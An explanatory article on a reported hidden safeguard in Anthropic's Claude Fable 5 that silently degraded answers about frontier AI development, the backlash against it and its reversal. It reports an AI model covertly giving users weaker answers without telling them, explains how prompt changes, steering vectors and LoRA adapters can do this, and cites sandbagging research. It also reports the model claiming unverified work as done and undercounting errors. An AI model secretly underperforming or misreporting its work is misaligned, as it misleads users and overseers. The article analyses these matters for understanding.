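# Anthropic's apology for the hidden AI-research guardrail in Claude Fable 5

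## What Anthropic released, hid and apologized for

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The American company Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards, or guardrails, which are measures added around or inside a model to stop it from helping with certain tasks. One of them applied to requests about building frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the day. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers and gave users no sign of it.

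Anthropic disclosed the practice in a long technical document published alongside the model. A reader quoted the passage in an online forum within about an hour, and a protest among AI researchers grew through the next day. Late on 10 June, California time, Anthropic apologized for hiding the limit and promised to make it visible, but kept it in place.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 belongs to what Anthropic calls its Mythos class. The first model in that class, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026, and Anthropic judged it too good at finding weaknesses in software to release to everyone. Only a limited group of organizations that defend important software could use it, through a program called Project Glasswing. According to its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once its safeguards were strong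 enough to prevent misuse, and by June it considered them strong enough.

Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes both as configurations of a single new model. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 has extra ones, some of which Anthropic lifted for Mythos 5, starting with those on cybersecurity. Anthropic did not train Fable 5 to be weaker, and when no safeguard is triggered, its users get roughly what the Glasswing partners get.

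The third model, Claude Opus 4.8, is older and less capable, and takes over certain requests that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repair tasks from real software projects, Anthropic reported scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5, 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of coding tasks in a command-line environment, the scores were 88.0%, 84.3% and 82.7%, respectively. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on and attributed its slightly lower scores on some tests to them, including the transfer of some requests to Opus 4.8. A user who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 still has a strong model, but the drop on difficult programming work can be around eleven percentage points.

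### Classifiers and fallback

Most of Fable 5's new safeguards depend on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and flag those in a restricted category. According to Anthropic's help page, the checks run automatically on every user request. If the classifier finds nothing, Fable 5 answers as usual. If it flags the request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. Anthropic calls this handover "fallback".

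Anthropic's own apps work this way. When developers build Fable 5 into their own software through an API (a programming interface), the system blocks the flagged request and returns a reason, unless the developer has arranged for another model to handle it.

The classifier error that matters most here is the false positive, in which a harmless request is flagged. False positives happen partly because the same question can be useful to a security professional or a biologist and dangerous in the hands of an attacker, as Anthropic pointed out in the launch post. One of its examples was the design of adeno-associated viruses, small viruses used to carry gene therapies into the body. A model that can predict how a genetic change will affect the virus's outer shell can help with a treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 hand over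 most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, and said it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible.

Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios that day that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would end up with Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic was therefore open from the start that its visible safeguards would block too much.

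### Four restricted areas, one of them hidden

At launch Anthropic's new safeguards covered four areas:

- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and which a rival can use to copy abilities it did not develop;
- the development of frontier language models.

Flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation went visibly to Opus 4.8, but those in frontier model development did not. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the system card's original text at length. Anthropic wrote there that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The user instead got a weaker answer from Fable 5 itself, which Anthropic produced by methods such as altering the user's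 prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

Anthropic's examples of the targeted work in the card were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a new model its first and largest body of training text), the infrastructure for spreading one training run over many machines, and the design of accelerators, the specialized chips used for such training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so most programmers would never have encountered it. Frontier laboratories and research groups working on training methods were the kind of organizations it would affect, and their researchers could not tell from a reply that the safeguard had been applied.

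According to the card, Fable 5 did not hand these requests to another model, though several accounts describe a silent handover. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that a researcher building an AI with Fable 5 would have ended up with a less capable model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a similar description. The difference matters somewhat because a request that goes to Opus 4.8 at least gets that model's best effort.

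From here on, "the frontier-development safeguard" means only this measure. Anthropic launched the hidden version on 9 June. Its replacement, the visible version, blocks a request or hands it to an Opus model, and tells the user.

The safeguard was hidden in the sense that users could not tell whether it had acted on a given request. Anthropic had publicly disclosed that it existed, in a paragraph of the 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic publishes a system card with every major release to report a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

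Anthropic also did not draw attention to the paragraph. In the launch post, which far more people were likely to read, Anthropic described the classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, promised to tell users whenever one of them led to a handover, and referred readers to the system card for its wider suite of safeguards. It did not mention frontier model development. Axios's launch-day report covers the same material as the post and also omits frontier model development.

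Anthropic rewrote the disputed passage in the card on 11 June to describe the visible version of the guardrail, and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. The hidden version now appears mainly in a short section on the model's welfare, where Anthropic mentions an initial version, since replaced, that involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

### From release to reversal in 37 hours

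The first news reports of the release appeared at about 1 PM US Eastern time on Tuesday 9 June; Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, is time-stamped 1:00 PM. On the technology forum Hacker News, a reader pasted the disputed passage into the *System Card* thread 52 minutes after somebody posted the link to the card, according to the thread's time stamps. A post by Jonathon Ready brought the passage to more people. Willison linked to Ready's post on 10 June, quoted the passage at greater length, and said he believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

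By then the protest was well under way. It had begun a few hours after the release, according to Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (2026), timestamped 1:43 PM Eastern on Wednesday 10 June. The article quoted, among others, Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist. The phrase "secret sabotage" came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy. Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy, but the recurring complaint in the coverage was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic had not answered Fortune's request for comment.

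Anthropic announced the reversal in a statement to Maxwell Zeff of Wired, a nearly identical one to Fortune, and a longer explanation on X from ClaudeDevs, its account for developers. Some reports date the change to Wednesday 10 June and others to Thursday 11 June, mostly because of time zones. The ID number of every X post encodes when it was posted, and the ID of the ClaudeDevs post, which Anthropic links from the card's list of corrections, gives a time of 05:56 UTC on 11 June. That was 10:56 pm on Wednesday in San Francisco and 1:56 am on Thursday in New York. Quiroz-Gutierrez accordingly wrote of Wednesday, while Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, relayed the news from Wired at 09:00 UTC on Thursday.

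The time stamp on Goldman's revised article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), is misleading. The article contains the apology and is stamped 1:43 PM on 10 June, the day after the launch, but an earlier version with the same stamp reports no response from Anthropic. Fortune evidently added the apology later without updating the time stamp. About 37 hours passed between the first reports of the release and the ClaudeDevs post in which Anthropic publicly disowned the hidden version in detail. The replacement was due to arrive "starting this week", so some users may have had the hidden version for a little longer.

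Soon after the change, on 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers following a US government order. The order concerned national security and, reportedly, a way around the cybersecurity safeguards.

### What the apology was for

Anthropic expressed regret for hiding the guardrail, although some summaries of the episode describe an apology for making it too restrictive. In the ClaudeDevs post, which Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had wanted to release the model quickly and had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly. It called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. Anthropic did not concede in the post that people building frontier models should have had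 Fable 5's full help.

Anthropic's actions also suggest that it was apologizing for hiding the restriction, not for making it too strict. From then on, requests in the restricted category would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, or the API would refuse them and give a reason. A spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez new arguments for keeping the restriction, including the wish to protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips. The company also warned that the new arrangement could block more harmless requests, telling Goldman that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers.

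The mistaken summary could have come from reading the words "not getting the balance right" alone, since they sound like an admission of having been too strict. It could also have come from Anthropic's real admissions of strictness about other safeguards. In its launch post on 9 June, before any protest, Anthropic described its new safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal", in a passage that led into the visible classifiers. In the ClaudeDevs thread that carried the apology, Anthropic separately promised to tune the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, and acknowledged that users found this frustrating. The promise is preserved in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Someone who read the whole thread as a single statement could think that Anthropic had apologized for all of it.

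Critics who wanted the restriction removed knew that it was still in place. Willison was glad that it would no longer be hidden, but added that it would be much better if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals entirely.

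## Why Anthropic wanted to limit help with building frontier models

Anthropic gave its reason for the frontier-development safeguard in the system card passage that disclosed it. It worried that Claude would help other developers build powerful AI systems sooner, and that some of them would guard those systems less carefully than Anthropic guards its own. The original text, which Willison quoted and Nathan Lambert reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, tied the measure to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic dropped those words when it rewrote the passage on 11 June, although they are the first step of its argument.

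### The argument from acceleration

A model that is good at programming and running experiments speeds up the development of the next model. Once it is on public sale, anyone can use it this way, including companies that train competing systems. Those companies then reach a dangerous level of capability sooner. If their protections against misuse, theft or loss of control are weaker than Anthropic's, the world becomes less safe even if Anthropic's own models do no harm.

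The later steps come from Section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of the catastrophic risks from all the company's models. Anthropic conceded there that it might be speeding up developers who would build similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It named three ways this could happen: others could distill its models; they could obtain leaked intellectual property, or study Claude and infer how to improve their own systems; and Anthropic's commercial success could attract investment to the whole field, while its large orders for computing power increased the supply.

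That list does not include a rival using Claude as a research assistant. In February, Anthropic mainly hoped to make progress against distillation. The June safeguard therefore applied an older concern to this new use of Claude, and the dropped words about models accelerating their own development connected the two.

Anthropic had internal evidence for that connection. Shortly before Fable 5 appeared, it published figures in *When AI builds itself*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors). As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of the year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll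 of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

The evidence on research judgment was weaker. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong next move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A rival using such a model would therefore mostly gain engineering speed, and would still need someone to decide what is worth trying.

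Anthropic did not claim to know how much harm the acceleration would do, and listed reasons on both sides in a footnote to the February report. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments and the public to adapt. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI may also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware is plentiful enough to allow even faster progress.

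Limiting rivals' access is narrower than slowing AI development as a whole. In its article on self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one that merely let "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. The safeguard fits this view because it slowed other developers and left Anthropic free to continue. The case for it also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers it slowed, which the safeguard could not check. It responded to the subject of a request, so a laboratory with excellent protections would have triggered it just as a reckless one would.

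Anthropic gave a second safety reason later in the system card. A Claude model with bad aims of its own might undermine research inside another AI company, where Anthropic has far less ability to monitor it. Anthropic thought this unlikely, but counted the safeguard as a moderate mitigating factor because rivals would have less incentive to use Fable 5 for significant AI research.

### The existing ban and the foreign adversaries

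Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The ban deters companies that would mind a lawsuit or the loss of their account, but it does much less to stop a group that signs up under another name. Anthropic argued in the card that technical enforcement "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The company also had reason to think that rivals were among its customers. In the February report, it expected major technology companies, including some other frontier developers, to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. Not every use of Claude inside a rival company breaks the ban, since plenty of programming there has nothing to do with training models.

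The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the restriction was standard across the industry. This is a fair description of the contracts. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's Gemini API terms barred them from using the service to develop models that compete with it. But Anthropic's comparison covered the contractual ban, and the protest was about technical enforcement. Lambert thought Fable 5's safety features were changing access to frontier AI in a way not seen before with modern language models.

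Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models and their system cards, understood Anthropic to have clarified after the protest that foreign adversaries were the primary target. The closest published source is the statement about the American and allied lead in chips that a spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez for an 11 June article. The spokesperson also mentioned the highly optimized software that runs those chips, and gave Claude helping adversaries optimize their own chips as one example of what the safeguards should prevent. The statement gives foreign adversaries as a reason for the safeguard but does not rank them above other targets.

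The national-security reason was also new. In the card's passage on the safeguard, Anthropic had written about the pace of AI development and developers with weaker protections, but had not mentioned any country. The closest precedent is the February footnote about preserving the democracies' lead, but there Anthropic was explaining why faster progress might be good. The national-security argument alone would support helping American developers and blocking Chinese ones. A filter based on a request's subject does neither, and American researchers were among those who complained. Anthropic could reply that it often cannot tell who is behind an account, so it has to restrict the subject for everyone. Mowshowitz made much the same point when he described terms of service and account bans as almost useless against such opponents.

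### How much Mythos 5 speeds up AI research

Although recent models are said to accelerate AI development, Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic judges the second condition by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

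On the first point, Anthropic relied mainly on what its staff saw in daily use. It examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. When one engineer asked the model to monitor a software release, it checked for only one type of error and reported no errors. After the problem was discovered, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

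On the second count, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 and Mythos Preview 158.91, with overlapping margins of error. Both models are above the earlier trend by a similar amount, but if the acceleration were compounding, Mythos 5 should be further above it. Anthropic's internal measures showed that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mostly in executing engineering tasks, but that this fell "well short" of doubling the overall pace. Anthropic has published only some of these measures, citing competitive reasons, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

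Anthropic's article offered an explanation for how employees could report four times the output while the company as a whole moved less than twice as fast. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast, that part takes a sixth of the original total time. The unchanged third still takes a third, so the whole job takes half as long as before. If AI speeds up a smaller share of the work by that factor, the overall gain is less than a doubling. Anthropic had already run into this problem when human review of code became a bottleneck.

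METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, also tested the model before its release. According to the extract in Anthropic's card, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's evaluations. It still misread nuanced instructions at times, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

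This gives Anthropic's conclusion limited support. METR could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities with the tasks it had, relied partly on a small amount of additional information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would need more time and tests. Anthropic could also no longer use its automated tests to show that a model was safely below the line, because Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them.

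In one of the card's tests, the model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the training run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The score is the original training time divided by the best time achieved, averaged over roughly 30 attempts. Mythos 5 reached 69.61 times the original speed, compared with 60.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast.

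Anthropic pointed out that the 70-fold result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and is not a real-world training speedup, so it does not mean a rival could train a frontier model 70 times faster. The result also depends on the hardware. Anthropic has published three figures for Mythos Preview: 42.42 originally, about 52 in the article, and 60.81 after it fixed a bug that had let the type of processor vary between runs. Comparing models on the same setup is more informative, and in that comparison Mythos 5 was about 14% ahead of its predecessor.

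Opus 4.8 scored only 32.64 on the same test, so a rival who gets it instead of Fable 5 loses substantial capability on this kind of work. The rival may be able to recover some of that loss, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after a single round of follow-up optimization and that its best attempts were much better than its average.

### Restricting rivals below the threshold

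Mowshowitz thought these results were in tension with the safeguard, or that something was missing. Anthropic had found, for the purposes of its own policy, that Mythos 5 was not close to automating AI research, yet it considered the model good enough at AI research to keep it from rivals on safety grounds. He took this to be a lower threshold for essentially the same capability. He also thought that speedups on small, well-specified tasks add up quickly, and that if Anthropic had to err, it should set this threshold too low.

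The two judgments can both be right if they call for different responses. Crossing the policy's threshold would trigger the much heavier protections that Anthropic recommends for the entire industry, while the safeguard restricts only one kind of request to one model. A light precaution makes sense at a lower level of risk than a heavy one, and a model can give a rival useful help long before it can replace the rival's staff.

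In May, before Fable 5 existed, METR (2026) had raised a related point in a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which could also contribute to the danger. On that view, one would want a lower bar for precaution.

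Anthropic applied such a bar in biology too, restricting Fable 5's help even though it had concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. But it called that judgment much less clear than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 could materially help a well-resourced team, whereas in AI research it said the model was not close to the threshold.

Later evidence brought the two judgments closer together. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to conduct automated research was accelerating. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded in its new risk report that the pace had still not doubled, but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that report, *Anthropic Risk Report*,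 gave scores from a test of how well models substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8%. Mowshowitz suggested several possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal, including the worry that it would accelerate others. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5.

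A lower bar therefore removes the contradiction, but when Anthropic explained the safeguard, it did not say how much of a speedup would make help to a rival too dangerous. As a result, nobody outside the company could say which future models should have the same restriction or when Anthropic should lift it. Anthropic also applied the bar only to other people. If a partial speedup is dangerous in a rival's hands, Anthropic also needs to justify using the model to build its successor, and the available justification is that Anthropic has better safeguards.

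### Safety or market position

Besides objecting to the secrecy, several critics thought that Anthropic was using the safety justification to protect its position, or at least that it would look that way. Dean Ball made a more careful version of the charge. According to Goldman, he wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of a familiar accusation that AI companies have talked up safety as a cover for acting like monopolists. His claim was about the policy's effect on the credibility of safety work, and it did not depend on Anthropic's motives.

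Jeremy Howard was more concerned with power. He argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path, because the leading laboratory would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. The frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, to slow down self-improvement, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else had access. Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

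That last step does not follow, because a laboratory in second place could use the top model to build a better one. The frontier would then advance under a new leader, who would have to accept the same rule. Howard's proposal would spread power more evenly, but whether it would slow AI development depends on how fast the followers move. Anthropic made a similar objection to a pause by a single company, saying it would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. Still, Howard had identified the real disagreement. Anthropic fears many developers having powerful systems and some being careless with them, while Howard fears a single company getting far ahead of the rest. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic, agreed with Howard and wrote on X that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity".

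In Interconnects, Lambert asked why Anthropic used visible classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation but not for AI research. He thought that if preventing dangerous acceleration were truly non-negotiable for the company's leaders, they would not have released the model with such an unclearly implemented filter for AI research. He concluded that the measure had far more to do with maintaining Anthropic's competitive position, and called it market entrenchment. Two days later, Anthropic somewhat weakened his argument by adopting the kind of classifier he had asked for. Lambert acknowledged in an edit that this addressed a key concern, but he did not think it fully repaired the broken trust.

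Anthropic had a commercial interest in limiting this help. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, as Goldman noted, and a model that helps competitors catch up is worth less to investors. But a company can have both a financial reason and a sincere safety reason for the same decision, and the concern about accelerating others was in print four months before Fable 5 came out.

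Mowshowitz thought the mix of motives hardly mattered. He argued that a company may legitimately refuse to let its product help build competing products, whether for safety, commercial reasons or both. Even Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights. Mowshowitz did object to the secrecy and to how insistently Anthropic had presented the measure as purely a safety mechanism. If the refusal is an ordinary commercial one, critics can fairly ask Anthropic to say so.

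Anthropic's own account of its strategy makes the two motives hard to separate. In the February report, Anthropic argued that several of its ways of reducing risk depend on its being a competitive frontier company, since other developers are more likely to copy safety practices that have been shown to work at the frontier. It added that it did not want to preserve this position regardless of the consequences. People who accept this reasoning can regard protecting Anthropic's lead as a safety measure in itself, while others will see the reasoning as a justification for self-interest.

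For biology, Anthropic was setting up a program to give vetted users the abilities that Fable 5 withheld, and it already had a verification program for cybersecurity work. Its description of the frontier-development safeguard includes no equivalent for AI developers who could show that they had "commensurate safeguards" of their own. Checking a competitor's protections would be difficult, and few competitors would welcome the inspection. Still, the lack of such a program supports the critics, because if the danger lies in careless developers, careful ones should have had some way to qualify.

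## How the hidden version weakened answers

When Anthropic's system detected that a request concerned frontier model development, it changed either the text Fable 5 received or the model itself to make the answer worse. For example, an engineer who asked why a training run on several thousand chips kept stalling would get a reply in the usual format and under Fable 5's name, but a less useful one than the model could have given.

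Anthropic described how it would weaken answers in one paragraph of Section 1.5 of the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original section in full. Anthropic said it would use "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of effectiveness on frontier model development, and added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." The last two statements are consistent if "helpfully" means that Fable 5 would attempt the task rather than refuse it.

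All three methods can take effect at inference, when a finished model produces answers. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organization Forethought, treats the episode as an example of a company steering a model away from its training at that stage. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that the methods are more complicated than the handovers in cybersecurity and biology because they alter either the model or the data presented to it. Prompt modification changes the data, while steering vectors and PEFT change how the model processes it.

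### Recognizing the request

Anthropic gave three examples of the work it targeted (pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design) but didn't define frontier development. Jonathon Ready, whose post helped spread the news, runs a small travel site and had trained his own reranker, a model that sorts search results. He was also adapting CLIP, a model linking images and text that he said had been frontier research five years earlier. Anthropic's examples suggest much larger projects, but without a definition it's unclear whether work like his was covered.

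Anthropic also did not explain how it found the requests. In the original passage, it mentioned only "detection methods", which it promised to make more precise. According to Forethought, a classifier triggered the weakening. This is plausible, since Anthropic used classifiers in the other three restricted areas and something had to select a small share of the traffic, but Anthropic did not mention one for this area in the original passage.

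When Anthropic rewrote the section on 11 June, it changed how it described enforcing the restriction from "through our safeguards" to "through classifiers". It is unclear from the wording whether Anthropic built a new classifier for the visible version or named one that was already running.

Anthropic also did not say whether the system judged each message separately or as part of the whole conversation, or whether a flag affected one reply or everything that followed. Programmers often let a model work through a task in dozens of steps, reading files and running commands. A single step might look like ordinary debugging even if the whole session is about training a large model.

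### Changing the prompt

A chatbot company's software usually combines the user's latest message with standing instructions and the earlier conversation into one text, called the prompt, which the model reads. Prompt modification means changing or adding to this text before the model answers.

Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant for a sourdough recipe, and the software adds a line telling the model to answer in general terms, without quantities or temperatures. The user's message looks the same on the screen. The reply is friendly and accurate but not much use for baking a loaf. The software could also weaken the answer by removing details from the question. If it replaced "sourdough with 80% water in a cast-iron pot" with "bread", the model would answer the vaguer question as well as it could.

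Research from before Fable 5 shows that instructions can weaken a model selectively. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter, Jaffe and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, on tests of dangerous knowledge while largely keeping their scores on harmless tests.

Adding an instruction is easy to do and to reverse, but it works only if the model follows the instruction without mentioning it. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. According to a passage that Forethought quotes, Claude should help "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it is falling short. An instruction to hold back silently goes against that training, so the model might ignore it or tell the user about it. Removing details from the request avoids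 this problem, as do methods that act on the model's internal workings.

### Steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to things people can recognize, such as a topic or a tone, and a steering vector pushes the activations along one of them:

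h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is a steering vector of the same length, and α sets the strength of the steering, with a negative value reversing its direction. The next layer receives h' instead of h. In a toy model with three activations, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0, 1, −1) and α is 0.5, then h' is (2, −0.5, 0). Large models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, and the software can repeat the addition for every token while the model writes its answer.

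A common way to find v is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart, Leech and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this technique, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding the difference to the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, as it wrote shifted the tone of its text. A developer who wanted to weaken a model's help with training infrastructure could compare expert answers with vague ones and steer the model towards the vague ones. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it built its vectors this way or used any in the launched version.

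Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and setting α to zero restores the original model. But a steering direction rarely affects only one thing. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) steered two small open models away from unwanted traits such as flattery. The traits weakened, but strong steering also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Anthropic also uses steering as a research tool. In tests for the Fable 5 card, it steered Mythos 5 to reduce the model's awareness of being graded. This also changed how the model communicated during coding tasks, which a user would see.

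Anthropic intended the frontier-development safeguard to make the model somewhat less capable, but only at frontier AI development. If the steering stayed on after the engineer's question about the stalled run, it could also weaken the next answer, about a spreadsheet. Anthropic's expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" would therefore have depended on choosing the direction well, keeping α small enough and switching the steering off at the right time.

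### Small trained additions

PEFT changes a model's behavior by training a small set of added or selected weights. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples and can adjust every weight. This takes a lot of computation for a large model and leaves the developer with a second full copy to store. The best-known form of PEFT is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

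Most of a layer's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA keeps such a matrix, W, fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. At this rank, BA can shift the layer's output in at most eight independent directions, and training determines which ones. Anthropic does not publish Fable 5's dimensions, so these sizes are only an illustration.

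The trained pair of matrices is called an adapter. A company can keep one main model running and attach the adapter only for certain requests, which would suit a safeguard like this one. To weaken help with chip design, for example, the company could train the adapter on chip-design questions paired with mediocre answers, and include unrelated questions with normal answers to keep the model's other behavior the same.

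In the sandbagging study, van der Weij and colleagues also fine-tuned models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. An adapter trained this way would need no separate system to detect which answers to weaken. But Anthropic wrote of what would happen "when these interventions are active", which suggests that it switched them on only for some requests.

How well a model keeps its other abilities depends on what the adapter teaches it. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA preserved the other abilities of models trained on programming and mathematics better than full fine-tuning did, though it usually taught them less of the new subject. This suggests that a small adapter does fairly little damage to the rest of what a model can do.

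Other experiments give more reason to worry. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect from narrow training on harmful advice, using a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible rank.

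Training an adapter to give a competitor vaguer answers is less extreme than training one to write insecure code, and an adapter attached only to flagged requests can't affect other requests. Still, teaching a model to covertly let its users down is close enough to these experiments that a developer would want to check for side effects. Anthropic originally included a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden version, meaning how well their behavior matched the company's intentions, but removed it on 11 June as no longer relevant.

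### What Anthropic left open

Because Anthropic's list uses "such as" and "or", it is unclear which methods the launched version used. It could have used one of the three, a combination of them, or a similar method. Anthropic's later phrase, "runtime modification", also fits more than one method.

In interviews with Anthropic before the release, Mythos 5 asked for welfare checks on "run-time modifications to its internals" and, according to Anthropic, specifically mentioned those in Fable. This suggests steering or an adapter, since changing the prompt wouldn't modify the internals. But Anthropic had given the interviewed copies a draft of the card, and they may have been responding to its list of possible methods.

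Anthropic also did not report how much worse the answers became. It could have aimed for the level of Opus 4.8, slightly below Fable 5's best, or much lower. Some of the effect of its visible safeguards can be traced. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. It did not compare answers to requests about frontier development with the hidden version on and off.

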